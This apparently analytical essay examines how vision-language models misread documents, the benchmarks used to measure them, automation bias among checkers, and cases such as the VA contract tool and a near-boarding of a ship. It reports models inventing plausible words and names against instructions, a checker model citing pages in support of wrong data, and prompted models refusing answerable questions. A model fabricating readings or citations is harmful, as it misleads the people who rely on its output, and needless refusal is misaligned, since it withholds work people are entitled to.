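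Qwen 3.6 in reasoning mode has a much lower median character error rate (CER) than DocTR, the best of the traditional programs, but a slightly higher mean CER. The median is the error rate of the middle page when all 175 are ranked by error rate, so how bad the worst pages are doesn't affect it, but it does raise the mean.

The two figures together show that Qwen did much better than DocTR on its good pages but worse on its bad ones. Qwen had a CER of 1.72% or less on 88 pages, so it must have averaged at least 20.7% on the other 87 to bring its mean up to 11.17%. DocTR can't have averaged more than 20.5% on its worst 87 pages, even if it made no mistakes on its best 87.

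A few pages where the transcription failed badly could explain most of this gap. CER has no upper limit because inserted characters count as errors, and a model stuck in a loop keeps inserting them. A single page with a CER of 1,000% would add 5.7 points to the mean. Failures this large are easy to notice, but a wrong name on an otherwise perfect page hardly changes the median or the mean.

### Four kinds of failure

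Gardella and colleagues also read the transcripts and found four recurring problems. The first is omission, where some models skipped the beginning, middle or end of a page. Others started well and then kept repeating the same characters, often when the page contained a long row of dots. These failures lose a lot of text, but they also raise the CER, so ordinary scoring detects them.

Silent spelling correction lowers the score less. Qwen 3.6 in reasoning mode corrected the misspelling "avejas" but kept "permamentes", so a historian can't tell from the transcript how the original author spelled. DocTR didn't seem to correct spelling, though it sometimes misread letters. Surya-OCR corrected less than the other vision-language models but often turned unclear Spanish words into English ones.

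Vision-language models can replace a printed word with the one they expect even when the document is easy to read. Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, altered about 5% of the characters in 1,455 clean, legible documents, for example by printing "sdanartd" for "standard". On the scrambled English words, traditional OCR never restored the original spelling, while Qwen3.5-4B did so 27% of the time and olmOCR-2 59%. The altered words also caused errors in the words around them. In one model, errors on the untouched words rose to 7.3 times their usual rate. However, Gemini-3-Flash restored none of the scrambled words, so a vision-language model can avoid this fault.

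Invented text is more serious. Given one unreadable patch of microfilm, most of the vision-language models that Gardella and colleagues compared wrote plausible words despite an explicit instruction to mark unreadable text. Different models produced different words for the same patch, which suggests the words came from the models' language priors rather than from faint traces of ink. Models also added people to lists of names, even where the print was clear.

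In the fourth kind of failure, a model replaces one person's name with another's, or one country with another. The replacement is of the right type and fits the sentence, so a reviewer who only checks whether the transcript makes sense will miss it. In most of the examples the print was clearly legible, so better scanning would not have prevented those errors.

Gardella and colleagues illustrate these failures but don't count them. *When Do VLMs Help Arabic Manuscript OCR?* (2026), which uses a different collection, attributes 47.7% of Tesseract's errors to omitted text, compared with 11.9% for vision-language models. Hallucination accounted for about 16% of the errors of two vision-language models, Qwen and Fanar-2, and 62.4% of those of a third, QARI-OCR. The categories are approximate, but the results fit the Uruguayan examples in that the newer systems omit less text and invent more.

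Smaller mistakes also change in kind. *Equal CER, Unequal Damage* (2026) measured how often a wrong letter turns a word into another real word, which a spellchecker can't flag. In printed German, 30% of the letter errors by general vision-language models did this, against 3% expected by chance. The share for traditional OCR was 4%. In printed English, the shares were similar, at 14% for vision-language models and 18% for traditional OCR. Only the vision-language models exceeded chance there, but traditional OCR would have left an editor no fewer real-word errors to find.

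### What a wrong name costs

Take a page of 2,000 characters that mentions a witness called María Suárez. Her name has 12 characters, counting the space. If a model replaces it with another name of the same length, it makes at most 12 substitutions, so the CER rises by at most

$$\frac{12}{2000}=0.6\%$$

or 0.6 percentage points. Names that resemble each other cost even less. "Marta Juárez" differs from "María Suárez" by two letters, so naming the wrong woman adds only 0.1 points.

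At Qwen's median CER of 1.72%, the same page would have about 34 character errors. These could be 34 missing accents, which would hardly bother a historian, or 17 swaps like the one above.

In *Entity-Aware Evaluation of OCR Systems for Historical Document Transcription*, Mariño, Belzarena and colleagues (2026) marked 5,209 mentions of people, places, organisations, dates and identifiers such as document numbers in the same 175 pages, to measure how accurately OCR systems transcribe them. Every system had a higher CER within these items than in the text as a whole. DocTR's, for example, was 16.3%, compared with 10.8% overall. Part of the difference may come from the scoring, because correct names can count as errors when a system reads a list in the wrong order. The researchers therefore also searched each transcript for exact matches, wherever they appeared.

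Qwen 3.6 without reasoning reproduced 85.4% of the items exactly, compared with 59.0% for DocTR. This is good evidence that a vision-language model can beat traditional OCR on critical fields as well as on ordinary words. But no other system reproduced even 60% of the personal names exactly, and Qwen with reasoning reproduced only 68.0% of all items, despite its lower median CER.

DocTR's mistakes were also easier to correct. When Mariño and colleagues allowed up to two wrong characters per item, DocTR rose from thirteenth place to fourth. Many of its errors involved accented vowels and the letter ñ, which leave a name recognisable. However, the comparison has a large gap because it checks only whether items on the page appear in the transcript, so it does not penalise a model for inventing names.

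### When leaving a blank is correct

Models are most likely to invent a reading where part of a field is missing. *Seeing is Believing?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces KIE-HVQA, a test for this situation. Its 400 test items include identity cards, invoices and prescriptions. The researchers used existing document images and artificial ones with fictional personal details, then blurred or covered some of the characters.

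The model should include a damaged character if a person could still recognise it, and leave a space if nobody could. In the researchers' example, the word "Beautiful" has a partly covered "e" and a completely covered "ti". The correct reading is "Beau", two spaces and "ful", even though any English speaker can guess the word. The rule is more useful on a prescription than for such a predictable word, because a pharmacist who saw a blank in place of a covered digit would know to call the doctor.

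The score measures similarity to the correct text, averaged over clear characters, unclear characters and the final answer. GPT-4o scored 30.2 out of 100, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 26.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 35.0. All three models are now old.

He and colleagues' remedy was to train a model with seven billion parameters to leave blanks. It first learned from worked examples that reason about which characters are visible. Reinforcement learning followed, in which the model produced several answers to each question and a program gave each answer a reward. Apart from further adjustments, the reward was

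$$r=c_1s_{\text{unclear}}+c_2s_{\text{clear}}+c_3s_{\text{final}}$$

where each $s$ is a similarity score and the $c$ values are weights. The software then compared each reward with the others in its group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}$$

Here std is the standard deviation, a measure of spread. Suppose the model leaves a covered digit blank in one answer, which scores 0.9, and guesses the digit in two others, which score 0.6 each. $A$ is 1.41 for the blank and −0.71 for each guess, so training makes the blank more likely and the guesses less likely.

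The trained model scored 58.1 overall and 61.3 on unclear characters, where GPT-4o scored 36.1. Rewarding only the clear characters reduced the score on unclear ones to 44.2, so practising on legible text was not enough to teach the model to handle damage. The trained model's performance on ordinary document questions barely changed.

The size of the improvement is less certain than these figures suggest. GPT-4o scored only 22.8 on clear characters, well below its score on unclear ones. It is unlikely to read crisp text worse than damaged text, so the test may partly measure whether a model's answers follow the expected format, which the trained model had been trained on. The published scores for the smallest and largest untrained Qwen2.5-VL models are also identical in every category, which looks like a copying mistake.

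### Signs that spell nothing

A model can also misread characters that are fully visible. In *When Semantics Mislead Vision*, Liu, Shu and colleagues (2025) edited a photograph of a sign so that "MOTEL" became "MMOTEL", and models still answered "MOTEL".

The researchers then assembled TextHalu-Bench, a set of 1,730 samples from existing collections of photographs, including street scenes and number plates. They looked for text that is hard to guess from meaning, such as isolated numbers, incomplete words and rare strings. Depending on the question, a model either lists the words it sees or chooses among several possible readings, including wrong ones with similar-looking characters. The score is F1, which combines the share of a model's answers that are right with the share of the right answers that it finds. Humans scored 96.8, GPT-4o 45.3 and the small open model Qwen2.5-VL-3B 48.3.

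Street signs differ from documents, but an account number on a bank statement is much like the isolated numbers in this test. The surrounding words barely help predict the next digit, so the language prior can only mislead the model.

To find the source of the errors inside the models, Liu and colleagues calculated how strongly each of a model's successive processing layers favoured the wrong token over the right one. Layers that gave more attention to the part of the image containing the text favoured the wrong token less, with correlations between −0.68 and −0.80.

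Their remedy uses this pattern during decoding and needs no training. A procedure called ZoomText first uses the model's attention to estimate where the text is. A second one, Grounded Layer Correction, finds the layer $\ell^*$ that attends most to that area and mixes a little of its internal state, $H^{(\ell^*)}$, into the state of the final layer, $H^{(L)}$:

$$\hat H=0.9\,H^{(L)}+0.1\,H^{(\ell^*)}$$

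The model then chooses its next token from the mixture. This raised Qwen2.5-VL's score by 5.5 points to 53.8 and Mini-Monkey's by 4.1 points to 50.6. LLaVA-NeXT, which is worse at reading text, gained only 0.6 points. Qwen took about a third longer to answer. Prompting it to check its first answer against the image more than doubled the time and added only 0.2 points. The correction seems worthwhile, but it leaves Qwen 43 points below human readers.

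### Where errors enter a long document

A system processing a long report can make an error before its language model has read anything. *Locating Failure in Visually Rich Document Understanding Systems* (2026) traces such errors by changing one stage of a system at a time. The main experiments used the model Qwen3-VL-8B and 1,091 questions about 135 documents.

Some errors came from the parser, the program that converts a page to text. One guidebook listed markets in the Los Angeles area, numbered from 14 to 26. Two of the three parsers kept all the names but lost the row layout, and the model counted 26 markets instead of 13. The model answered correctly when the third parser preserved the rows, or when it received the page image along with one of the flattened lists. Across documents created on a computer, the choice of text source changed accuracy by up to 15.7 points when the model received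 only text. With page images added, the difference shrank to 4.2 points.

Images introduced errors of their own. One question was which temperature, a setting that controls randomness, gave ChatGPT the highest score in a table. Given only the image at low and medium resolution, the model found the right table but misread its small digits and answered 0.5 instead of 0.1. Across all table questions, accuracy from images alone rose from 25.3% at low resolution to 42.4% at high resolution. When the model also had parsed text, accuracy was 48.8% at both resolutions. Text and images can thus each compensate for errors in the other, and a system that uses both depends less on a perfect scan.

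Accuracy also depended on which pages the model was given. On questions that needed several pages, omitting one of them cut accuracy from 39.2% to below 19%. When the model had every page it needed plus three irrelevant ones that resembled the question, overall accuracy fell by 6.3 points. The net drop was much smaller than the share of answers that changed, about one in five, because 13.3% went from right to wrong while 7.0% went from wrong to right.

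Telling the model to decline when the evidence was missing raised the share of unanswerable questions it declined from 45.5% to 74.6%, but also raised the share of answerable questions it refused from 6.2% to 27.7%. When the prompt asked it to reason first, the model declined 85.5% of the unanswerable questions and refused 19.9% of the answerable ones. A second model, Gemma-3-12B, gained little from reasoning first, so a prompt that works for one system may not work for another.

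Newer models still make many reading errors. *VELD-QA* (Sourati, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models the exact pages that contained the answers. Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 81.7%, followed closely by Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. On tables from financial reports, the nine models averaged only 28.9%. When GPT-5.4 received a human transcription of each table along with the page image, its accuracy on these questions rose from 27.7% to 68.5%. More than half of its lost marks therefore came from misreading the table rather than from faulty reasoning about the figures.

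## How fewer errors can lead to more harm

If a system reads the same documents with fewer mistakes, and people check its output as carefully as before, it does less harm. But when a system becomes more accurate, an office has good reason to give it more documents and spend less time checking each one. More mistakes can then affect decisions even as the error rate falls.

### A simple model of harm

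Expected harm is the product of four quantities:

$$H=N\times e\times(1-c)\times k$$

Here $N$ is the number of readings, $e$ is the error rate, $c$ is the share of errors that people catch in time, and $k$ is the average harm from a missed error. Each reading covers one critical field, such as the dose on a prescription. An office that reads 10,000 fields with a 5% error rate makes 500 errors, and if its staff catch 80% of them, 100 get through. The table compares this with a better system with a 1% error rate.

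| | Readings | Error rate | Share caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 10,000 | 5% | 80% | 100 |
| Better system, nothing else changes | 10,000 | 1% | 80% | 20 |
| Better system, weaker checking | 10,000 | 1% | 30% | 70 |
| Better system, more documents | 100,000 | 1% | 80% | 200 |
| Better system, both changes | 100,000 | 1% | 30% | 700 |

Weaker checking alone cancels more than half of the improvement, but the office still misses fewer errors than it did with the worse system. A tenfold increase in volume alone doubles the original number of missed errors, even with the better system. With both changes, the office misses seven times as many errors as it did originally.

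Harm rises when

$$\frac{N_1}{N_0}\times\frac{1-c_1}{1-c_0}\times\frac{k_1}{k_0}>\frac{e_0}{e_1}$$

where 0 marks the old system and 1 the new one. The two sides are equal at break-even. In the last row of the table, the left side is 10 × 3.5 × 1 = 35 and the right side is only 5. To break even at 100,000 readings, staff would have to catch 90% of the errors, which is more than they caught before. If they catch only 30%, the office breaks even at about 14,300 readings.

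If the number of documents and the harm per error stay the same, weaker checking can raise total harm only if the old checks were very good. The office in the example could stop checking altogether and still miss no more than 100 errors, the same as before. But in a pharmacy where a second pharmacist catches 95% of misread doses, only 25 errors in 10,000 readings get through with the old system. If the pharmacy buys the better system and drops the second pharmacist, 100 errors get through.

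*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a theoretical paper on how institutions can keep up with AI-generated material, uses the same product without the cost term. Naito also points out that an institution sees only the errors it catches. In the example, staff catch 400 errors with the old system and 300 with the new one, despite the tenfold rise in volume. A manager who judges the new system by the log of corrections will think it is a great success, even though missed errors have risen from 100 to 700.

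The average harm per missed error, $k$, may also change. An office that once used a mediocre reader to sort its post might use a good one to read prescriptions, so $k$ can grow along with $N$. If $k$ rises more than fivefold, the better system does more harm even if the volume and checks stay the same.

### More documents for the same checkers

The table depends heavily on the jump from 10,000 readings to 100,000, and the evidence for such jumps is indirect. Machine reading is getting cheaper, as Xu and colleagues' savings on long documents show, which makes it worthwhile to process files that nobody would have opened before. Naito gathers figures on a related trend, the growth in submissions. The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. This shows how AI can give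 an office more to read, but not that offices process more documents because machine reading has become more accurate.

If volume does grow, checking is likely to suffer. Naito's condition for real review is

$$V\times L\le C$$

where $V$ is the number of items, $L$ is the time a proper check takes and $C$ is the time that reviewers have. At three minutes a check, 10,000 readings take 500 hours and 100,000 take 5,000. Staff who still have only 500 hours can give each reading 18 seconds or check one in ten properly. If they check a random tenth and catch 80% of the errors there, they catch 8% of all errors, so the 30% in the table isn't especially gloomy. Naito cites evidence from patent offices that time matters in this way. When a promotion cuts the hours an examiner has for each application, the examiner searches less and grants more patents, and those patents are less valid on average.

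Hiring more checkers only delays overload if the load keeps compounding. Naito calculates that doubling the staff of an office whose load grows by 30% a year delays overload by only 2.6 years. But Naito limits the argument to places where anyone may submit material, such as courts and patent offices, and excludes a hospital's fixed medical staff, whose caseload the hospital controls. The argument fits a benefits office that must accept every claim, but not an archive that can decide how many boxes to scan.

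### What people catch

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and to discount evidence against it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the size of this bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, studied it in a task very close to document reading. They asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves to control the errors. Each participant saw ten tables, one per screen, and decided whether the figure shown with each was right. The researchers scored the last seven, four of which came with a wrong figure.

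With the source in front of them, participants caught 82% of the errors in which the figure itself was garbled, for instance by confused digits. They caught about 77% when the figure came from the wrong cell of the table, such as one for another year, but only 31% when they needed to apply the accounting rules printed on the screen.

These rates are close to the 80% and 30% in the harm table, but here the difference comes from the kind of error, not from checkers taking less care. Suppose 400 of an old system's 500 errors are garbled digits and 100 break an accounting rule. At the rates Beck and colleagues measured, checkers miss 72 of the garbled digits and 69 of the rule errors, or 141 in all. A better system that gets every digit right leaves only the 100 rule errors, and checkers still miss 69 of them. The share they catch drops from 72% to 31%, but they miss about half as many errors.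 A drop in the catch rate is harmless if it happens only because the easy errors are gone, but it adds to the harm when people start to miss errors they used to catch.

Beck and colleagues tested for this effect by making the first three figures either all right or all wrong, which made no meaningful difference to how people checked the other seven. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by contrast, cites research in which early experience with a system strongly shaped later behaviour. But three correct figures are a poor test of what months of correct output would do, and more than half of the later figures were wrong, so people had little chance to become less careful. With a 1% error rate, a checker sees 99 correct fields for every wrong one. Naito cites research showing that reviewers check less when errors are rare and miss a disproportionate share of them, but gives no rate for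 the formula, so the 30% in the harm table remains an assumption.

The effort of correcting a figure had a clearer effect. Half the participants had to type in the right value whenever they rejected a figure, and they accepted more wrong figures than the other half. They also rejected fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%. A small bonus for the best performers didn't help. People with a favourable view of AI missed more errors than sceptics did, so an office that asks its keenest users to do the checking may miss more errors too.

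Wrong suggestions can mislead professionals too. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, who gave 27 radiologists mammograms with AI ratings that were deliberately wrong in 12 of the 40 cases. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the cases correctly when the AI was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly. These differences are between good and bad advice, so they overstate how much accuracy the radiologists lost compared with having no advice.

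People seem to resist wrong AI advice better when they commit to their own answer first. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants made an identification before they saw the AI's advice. Members of the public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 9.0% of the time, and cadets at the US Military Academy did so 3.9% of the time. The task was different from reading mammograms, so the order of steps may not explain the lower rates. A person checking documents could similarly read each field before seeing the machine's answer and then compare the two. That takes about as long as working without the machine, so an office would probably do it only for a few critical fields.

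*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task, while all four that found no bias used experts on tasks that fitted their jobs. Three more realistic studies with experts did find the bias, but it was much weaker. Trained staff may therefore catch more errors than Beck and colleagues' online participants did, but the radiologists' results are a reason for an office to measure this rather than assume it.

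### Making errors easier to catch

An office can also raise the share of errors caught by changing what checkers see. *FlowExtract* (2026), a paper on software that extracts procedures from maintenance flowcharts, summarises research which found that people notice a missing entry more easily than a wrong one. It recommends that such software leave out doubtful items and let an expert fill the gaps.

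Checkers also need quick access to the source. *EviStreams* (2026), a tool for extracting data from medical studies, lets a reviewer expand any value to see the sentence and page it came from. This should reduce the time per check, $L$, and let the same staff check more. It can't help much if the software has quoted the wrong sentence and the reviewer doesn't look further.

Another option is for people to check only the fields where the model makes the most errors. In *Who Fails Where?* (2026), a language model extracted data from ultrasound reports. It got 97.3% of dates and 92.7% of numbers right, but only 77.3% of categories and 80.0% of free-text entries. If a report had equal numbers of each, checking only the categories and free text would cover half the fields and about 81% of the errors. But this would leave numbers such as doses unchecked. Automatic rules can reject an impossible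 dose, but not one that is possible but wrong, so an office should rank fields by the harm an error could cause as well as by error rate.

*Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (2025) reports that, on average, 76% of an AI system's checks on application fields needed no human intervention, in a sample of about 7,000 checks on 200 applications. That figure includes results that were obviously wrong, but someone still has to look at a result to notice an obvious error. An evaluator with a new application also doesn't know in advance which results need attention, so the figure doesn't show how much checking an office can skip.

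Using a second machine as the checker has worked badly in at least one test. *Expediting data extraction using a large language model and scoping review protocol* (2025) tested whether a language model could find errors planted in data that people had extracted from ten sources. The model caught one of ten wrong publication dates and none of the 40 cells with swapped contents. For those cells, it cited page numbers in support of the wrong entries. Current models are probably better at this, but a checker that produces a false citation can be worse than none, because it gives people a reason to stop checking.

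### One model, many offices

Two clerks who misread the same faint date will often misread it differently, so comparing their records exposes the error. This check does not protect two offices that use the same model. Given the same page and prompt, a model that always picks its most probable token should produce the same output in both offices. Even when the scans differ slightly, the model's language prior pulls unclear text towards the same guess.

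If two readers each make mistakes 1% of the time and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong about the same field once in 10,000 readings. If they use the same model on the same page, both will be wrong once in 100, and their answers will match, so comparing one office's records with another's won't catch these errors. The same thing happens on a smaller scale when several people check one machine's suggestions. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research showing that errors in machine-suggested labels follow a pattern, whereas errors in purely human work are more random. They warn that agreement among checkers can therefore make the data look better than it is.

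Sharing one model doesn't necessarily increase the average number of errors, but it can make them happen together. Suppose 100 offices each process 1,000 copies of a form, and any given model has a 1% chance of having a flaw that makes it misread the form's layout on every copy. If each office uses an independent model, one office on average gets all its forms wrong, which is 1,000 forms. If all the offices share one model, the average is still 1,000, but there is a 99% chance that no forms are wrong and a 1% chance that all 100,000 are.

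A shared failure is harder to escape. Someone whose payslip one bank misreads can apply to another, unless every bank's software misreads it in the same way. The harm per error, $k$, then rises because applying elsewhere no longer helps. But the supplier can fix a shared fault everywhere at once, as Xerox tried to do with its scanners, and a mistake that recurs thousands of times is easier to spot when someone looks at the results together.

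Using different models restores some of the protection. Gardella and colleagues found that different models invented different words for the same unreadable patch of microfilm. An office that ran two models and flagged every disagreement would catch many of these invented words without expert knowledge of the archive, though it would pay to process each page twice.

### The people who read documents now

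An obvious objection is that human readers make mistakes too. In the harm table, the chance that a reading contains a missed error falls from 1% with the old system to 0.7% with the new one, even with weaker checking. The total number of missed errors rises only because the office processes 90,000 more readings, so we need to know what would otherwise have happened to those readings.

If clerks used to read the extra 90,000 fields, the comparison should include their mistakes. The new system misses 600 more errors than the old one, which is 0.67% of 90,000. If the clerks left mistakes in more than 0.67% of the fields, switching to the new system reduces the total number of errors. If nobody read the fields before and no decision depended on them, all 600 errors are new.

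Naito rejects the general form of this reply, arguing that where errors are very costly, the absolute number of serious failures should set the limit. That seems right for the second situation, in which an institution starts making new kinds of decisions because reading documents has become cheap. It is less persuasive for the first, because a rule that counts only the machine's mistakes does not help patients whose prescriptions a tired clerk would have misread.

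Few studies measure human error in a way that would allow a fair comparison with a machine's. People scored slightly below 100% even on Liu and colleagues' test of reading text in photographs. In *Who Fails Where?*, human readers and the language model made mistakes in different kinds of field. People also introduce errors when they check. For one table in Beck and colleagues' experiment, the AI's figure was technically correct, but participants had to know two ways of counting emissions to see this, and only 21% got it right. None of these results gives the error rate of an experienced clerk copying a familiar form, so an office that wants to know whether a machine would do better has to measure its own staff.

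The formula also leaves out the harm of waiting. The US Department of Veterans Affairs receives over two million disability claims a year and takes 130 days on average to decide one, according to an internal email that the news organisation ProPublica published in 2025. At that rate, about 700,000 claims are waiting at any time. A small pilot had cut the time to under 30 days for 3% of recent claims, and the official who wrote the email hoped that AI and other changes could do the same for most of the rest.

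Suppose machine reading saved 100 days per claim, and each missed error added a year of appeals. If 0.7% of claims had missed errors, the average claimant would save 100 days and lose about two and a half to errors. Even a fairly error-prone system would then be worth having, although the real saving would be smaller because reading documents takes up only part of the 130 days. The result is different for a misread dose, because an appeal can't undo an overdose.

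### The Veterans Affairs contracts

The VA has also used AI to read its contracts, with poor results. In February 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to review their contracts within 30 days. In June, ProPublica reported how the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body then run by Elon Musk, had reviewed the VA's contracts. Sahil Lavingia, a DOGE software engineer with no background in health care or government, started at the VA on March 17. The next day, he wrote a tool to find "munchable" contracts, his term for those the VA could cancel.

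The tool used older OpenAI models and gave them only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, about 2,500 words. The models received text rather than page images, so the case did not involve a vision-language model misreading a scan. The tool first extracted details such as the contract's number and total value, then judged from the same opening pages whether the contract directly supported patient care.

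The first step valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. Some wrong values came from outdated versions of contracts and others from irrelevant numbers on the page. The correct values were in public databases. In the second step, the tool flagged a contract to maintain ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely. It had marked every field for that contract "not found", so it should have returned no verdict. Instead, it cited the lack of evidence of patient care as a reason to cancel.

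The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts, and ProPublica found that the VA had cancelled at least two dozen of them, including one for maintaining a gene sequencing device used in cancer research and another for blood sample analysis. The VA said it had ended nearly 600 contracts overall. Democrats on the Senate's veterans committee later counted 655 and said the department's lists were incomplete and inaccurate. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Angus King wrote to the VA's inspector general to criticise DOGE's use of AI and request an investigation into the cancellations and their consequences for veterans.

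It is unclear how far the tool's mistakes caused the cancellations. Lavingia said that people reviewed every contract before the VA ended it and that staff later corrected the dollar values. The VA also described several rounds of review. But employees told ProPublica that in an earlier round, before Lavingia arrived, they sometimes had only hours to defend a contract, and one email limited the justification to 255 characters, which leaves even an expert reviewer little room to explain.

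The case illustrates the effect of volume well. Lavingia said that reviewing 90,000 contracts by hand in 30 days was impossible, so a review on that scale required the tool. The case doesn't show that better accuracy leads to more harm, since the tool was bad and DOGE used it anyway. If anything, the tool's crudest error was a useful warning, because anyone who sorted the list by value would have seen over a thousand contracts at the same price. A more accurate tool would have got the prices right but, with the same vague instructions about patient care, might still have flagged the ceiling lifts.

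### The ship that US forces nearly boarded

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the intelligence, according to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026). They found that a Special Operations Command analyst had used an AI chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo, and they called off the operation. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, and one of CNN's sources said the intelligence report had "almost started a war".

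The analyst queried the chatbot using intelligence related to the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo, but the published accounts do not establish whether the analyst gave it an image, a text file or a typed summary. The chatbot also reportedly drew on open sources and classified signals intelligence before it reached its conclusion. The mistake could have come from any of these sources or from faulty reasoning about accurate material, so the incident is not evidence about how well AI reads documents.

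The case is better evidence about how people check AI output. The analyst used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, and the familiar format apparently made them look like ordinary, vetted work. Readers had little reason to suspect that the findings were based on a chatbot's guess. Schuler also notes CNN's finding that the military has no single standard for verifying AI-generated information.

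The account rests on four anonymous sources, and CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying. Neither the Pentagon nor the command that employed the analyst answered CNN's questions. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reports that three senior Democratic senators have asked for inspectors general to have unrestricted access to investigate, but that the material the senators released does not independently establish the failure.

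If the account is right, officials caught the mistake only just before the boarding, by going back to the intelligence behind the report. Proofreading the report would not have helped, because nothing in its format revealed the error. In the harm formula, this case is a single reading with an enormous $k$, so a low average error rate is little reassurance.

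## Why a good benchmark score may not carry over to other documents

A published error rate is an average over one collection of documents. An office with a different mix of documents will usually get a different error rate, even if the system reads each kind of document as well as its developers reported.

### One system, two averages

Suppose a system gets 0.5% of characters wrong on clean print and 8% wrong on damaged scans. If $w_k$ is the share of the text that comes from documents of kind $k$, and $e_k$ is the error rate on that kind, the average is

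$$\bar e=\sum_k w_k e_k$$

If a system has an error rate of 0.5% on clean print and 8% on damaged scans, its average error rate depends on the mix of documents. On a benchmark that is 95% clean print and 5% damaged scans, the average is 0.95 × 0.5% + 0.05 × 8%, or about 0.9%. In an archive that is 30% clean print and 70% damaged scans, it is 0.30 × 0.5% + 0.70 × 8% = 5.75%, more than six times as high.

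The mix of documents can also change which system is better. A rival with error rates of 1% on clean print and 4% on damaged scans would do worse on the benchmark, at 1.15%, but would average only 3.1% in the archive. It would be the better choice when more than about 11% of the documents are damaged scans.

A model's score can vary widely between kinds of document. *Ancient-Bench* (2026) tests models on nine kinds of ancient Chinese writing and scores how similar each transcript is to the correct text. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 90.88 out of 100 on printed editions, 10.31 on oracle bones and 47.95 overall. The overall score gives all nine kinds equal weight, so it is too low to predict how the model would do on a library of printed books and too high for a museum's oracle bones.

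If developers publish a score for each kind of document, an office can recalculate the average for its own mix of documents. That won't help if the benchmark lacks a kind of document the office handles, or if the office's damaged scans are worse than the benchmark's.

### What the current benchmarks contain

OmniDocBench is the best-known test of converting whole pages to text. To build it, Ouyang, Qu and colleagues (2024) started with over 200,000 PDFs, used software to find 6,000 visually different pages, and narrowed these to 981. The pages, mostly in Chinese or English, came from books, slides, financial reports, textbooks, exam papers, magazines, academic papers, handwritten notes and newspapers. The current version, v1.6, has 1,651 pages, according to *WeVisDoc* (2026).

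Selecting for variety stops one common layout from dominating the score, but the benchmark's mix of documents doesn't match that of any particular office. The nine original kinds do not include medical records, court files or identity documents. The scoring also ignores headers, footers, page numbers and footnotes, because systems handle them inconsistently. The header of an official letter may well contain the date and case number.

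The top scores on v1.6 are very close. The *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba, lists Xiaomi-OCR-0 at 96.83 out of 100 and Alibaba's own OvisOCR3 at 96.74. The overall score is the average of the scores for text, tables and mathematical formulas. Xiaomi's model leads only because of its formula score, 98.50 against 97.66. OvisOCR3 is slightly better on both text and tables, so a benefits office whose documents contain no formulas should prefer it.

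OCRBench tests a wider range of skills through questions about images. Its successor, *OCRBench v2* (2025), has 10,000 questions in English and Chinese, covering 23 tasks and 31 kinds of scene. On the official leaderboard for March 2026, *ocrbench v2* (2026), the best averages were 68.1 for English and 66.2 for Chinese. The English leader, KDL Frontier, scored 92.2 for extracting information but only 40.7 for parsing (converting content such as tables into structured text). A firm that relied on the 68.1 average would underestimate how well the model extracts fields from receipts and overestimate how well it converts tables.

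Some of these scores also depend on the wording of the prompt. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored only 3.1 on the leaderboard for finding and reading text in an image. The organisers report that it reached 51.6 on the public questions when the prompt used the model's own coordinate format.

ParseBench is closer to office work. The *Infinity-Parser2 Technical Report* (2026) describes it as roughly 2,000 pages of business documents from fields including insurance and finance. According to the *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (2026), OCRia-1 scores 0.92 out of 1 on tables, 0.90 on text and 0.85 on charts. The next-best system scores 0.66 on charts, and some systems score close to zero on charts or text formatting, even if they read plain text well.

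*OCR in the Foundation Model Era*, a survey by Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), still finds gaps in benchmark coverage of multilingual content, long documents and real capture conditions such as phone photographs.

Training a model on whole-page scores can also leave its errors uncorrected. *PolyOCR-Venus* (2026) gives the example of a 1,000-character financial document that contains the amount 18,650. A model reads it eight times and writes either 18,850 or 18,350 each time. Every reading has one wrong character and scores 0.999. Because all eight scores are the same, reinforcement learning gives the model no signal to fix the digit.

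### From 96 to 65

*How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) introduces PureDocBench, which allows a cleaner comparison between good and bad images. Its developers used language models to write 1,475 new pages in ten fields, including medical records, legal contracts and invoices. Each page comes in three versions: a clean image, a digitally degraded one, and a recaptured one, such as a phone photograph of a printout.

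The developers tested 58 models. On average, digital degradation lowered scores by 3.34 points out of 100, and recapture lowered them by 11.61. TeleOCR ranked first on clean pages with 87.16 but scored 69.08 on recaptured ones, where Gemini 3.6 Flash rose from sixth place to first with 75.73. A claims office that receives phone photographs would have picked a weaker model if it had relied on the clean-page scores.

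The table compares five models on four benchmarks, using figures from the *OvisOCR3 Technical Report*. Real5 consists of 1,355 OmniDocBench pages that its developers recaptured under five conditions, including warped paper and uneven light. MDPBench covers digital and photographed documents in 17 language categories.

| Model | OmniDocBench v1.6 | Real5 | PureDocBench | MDPBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
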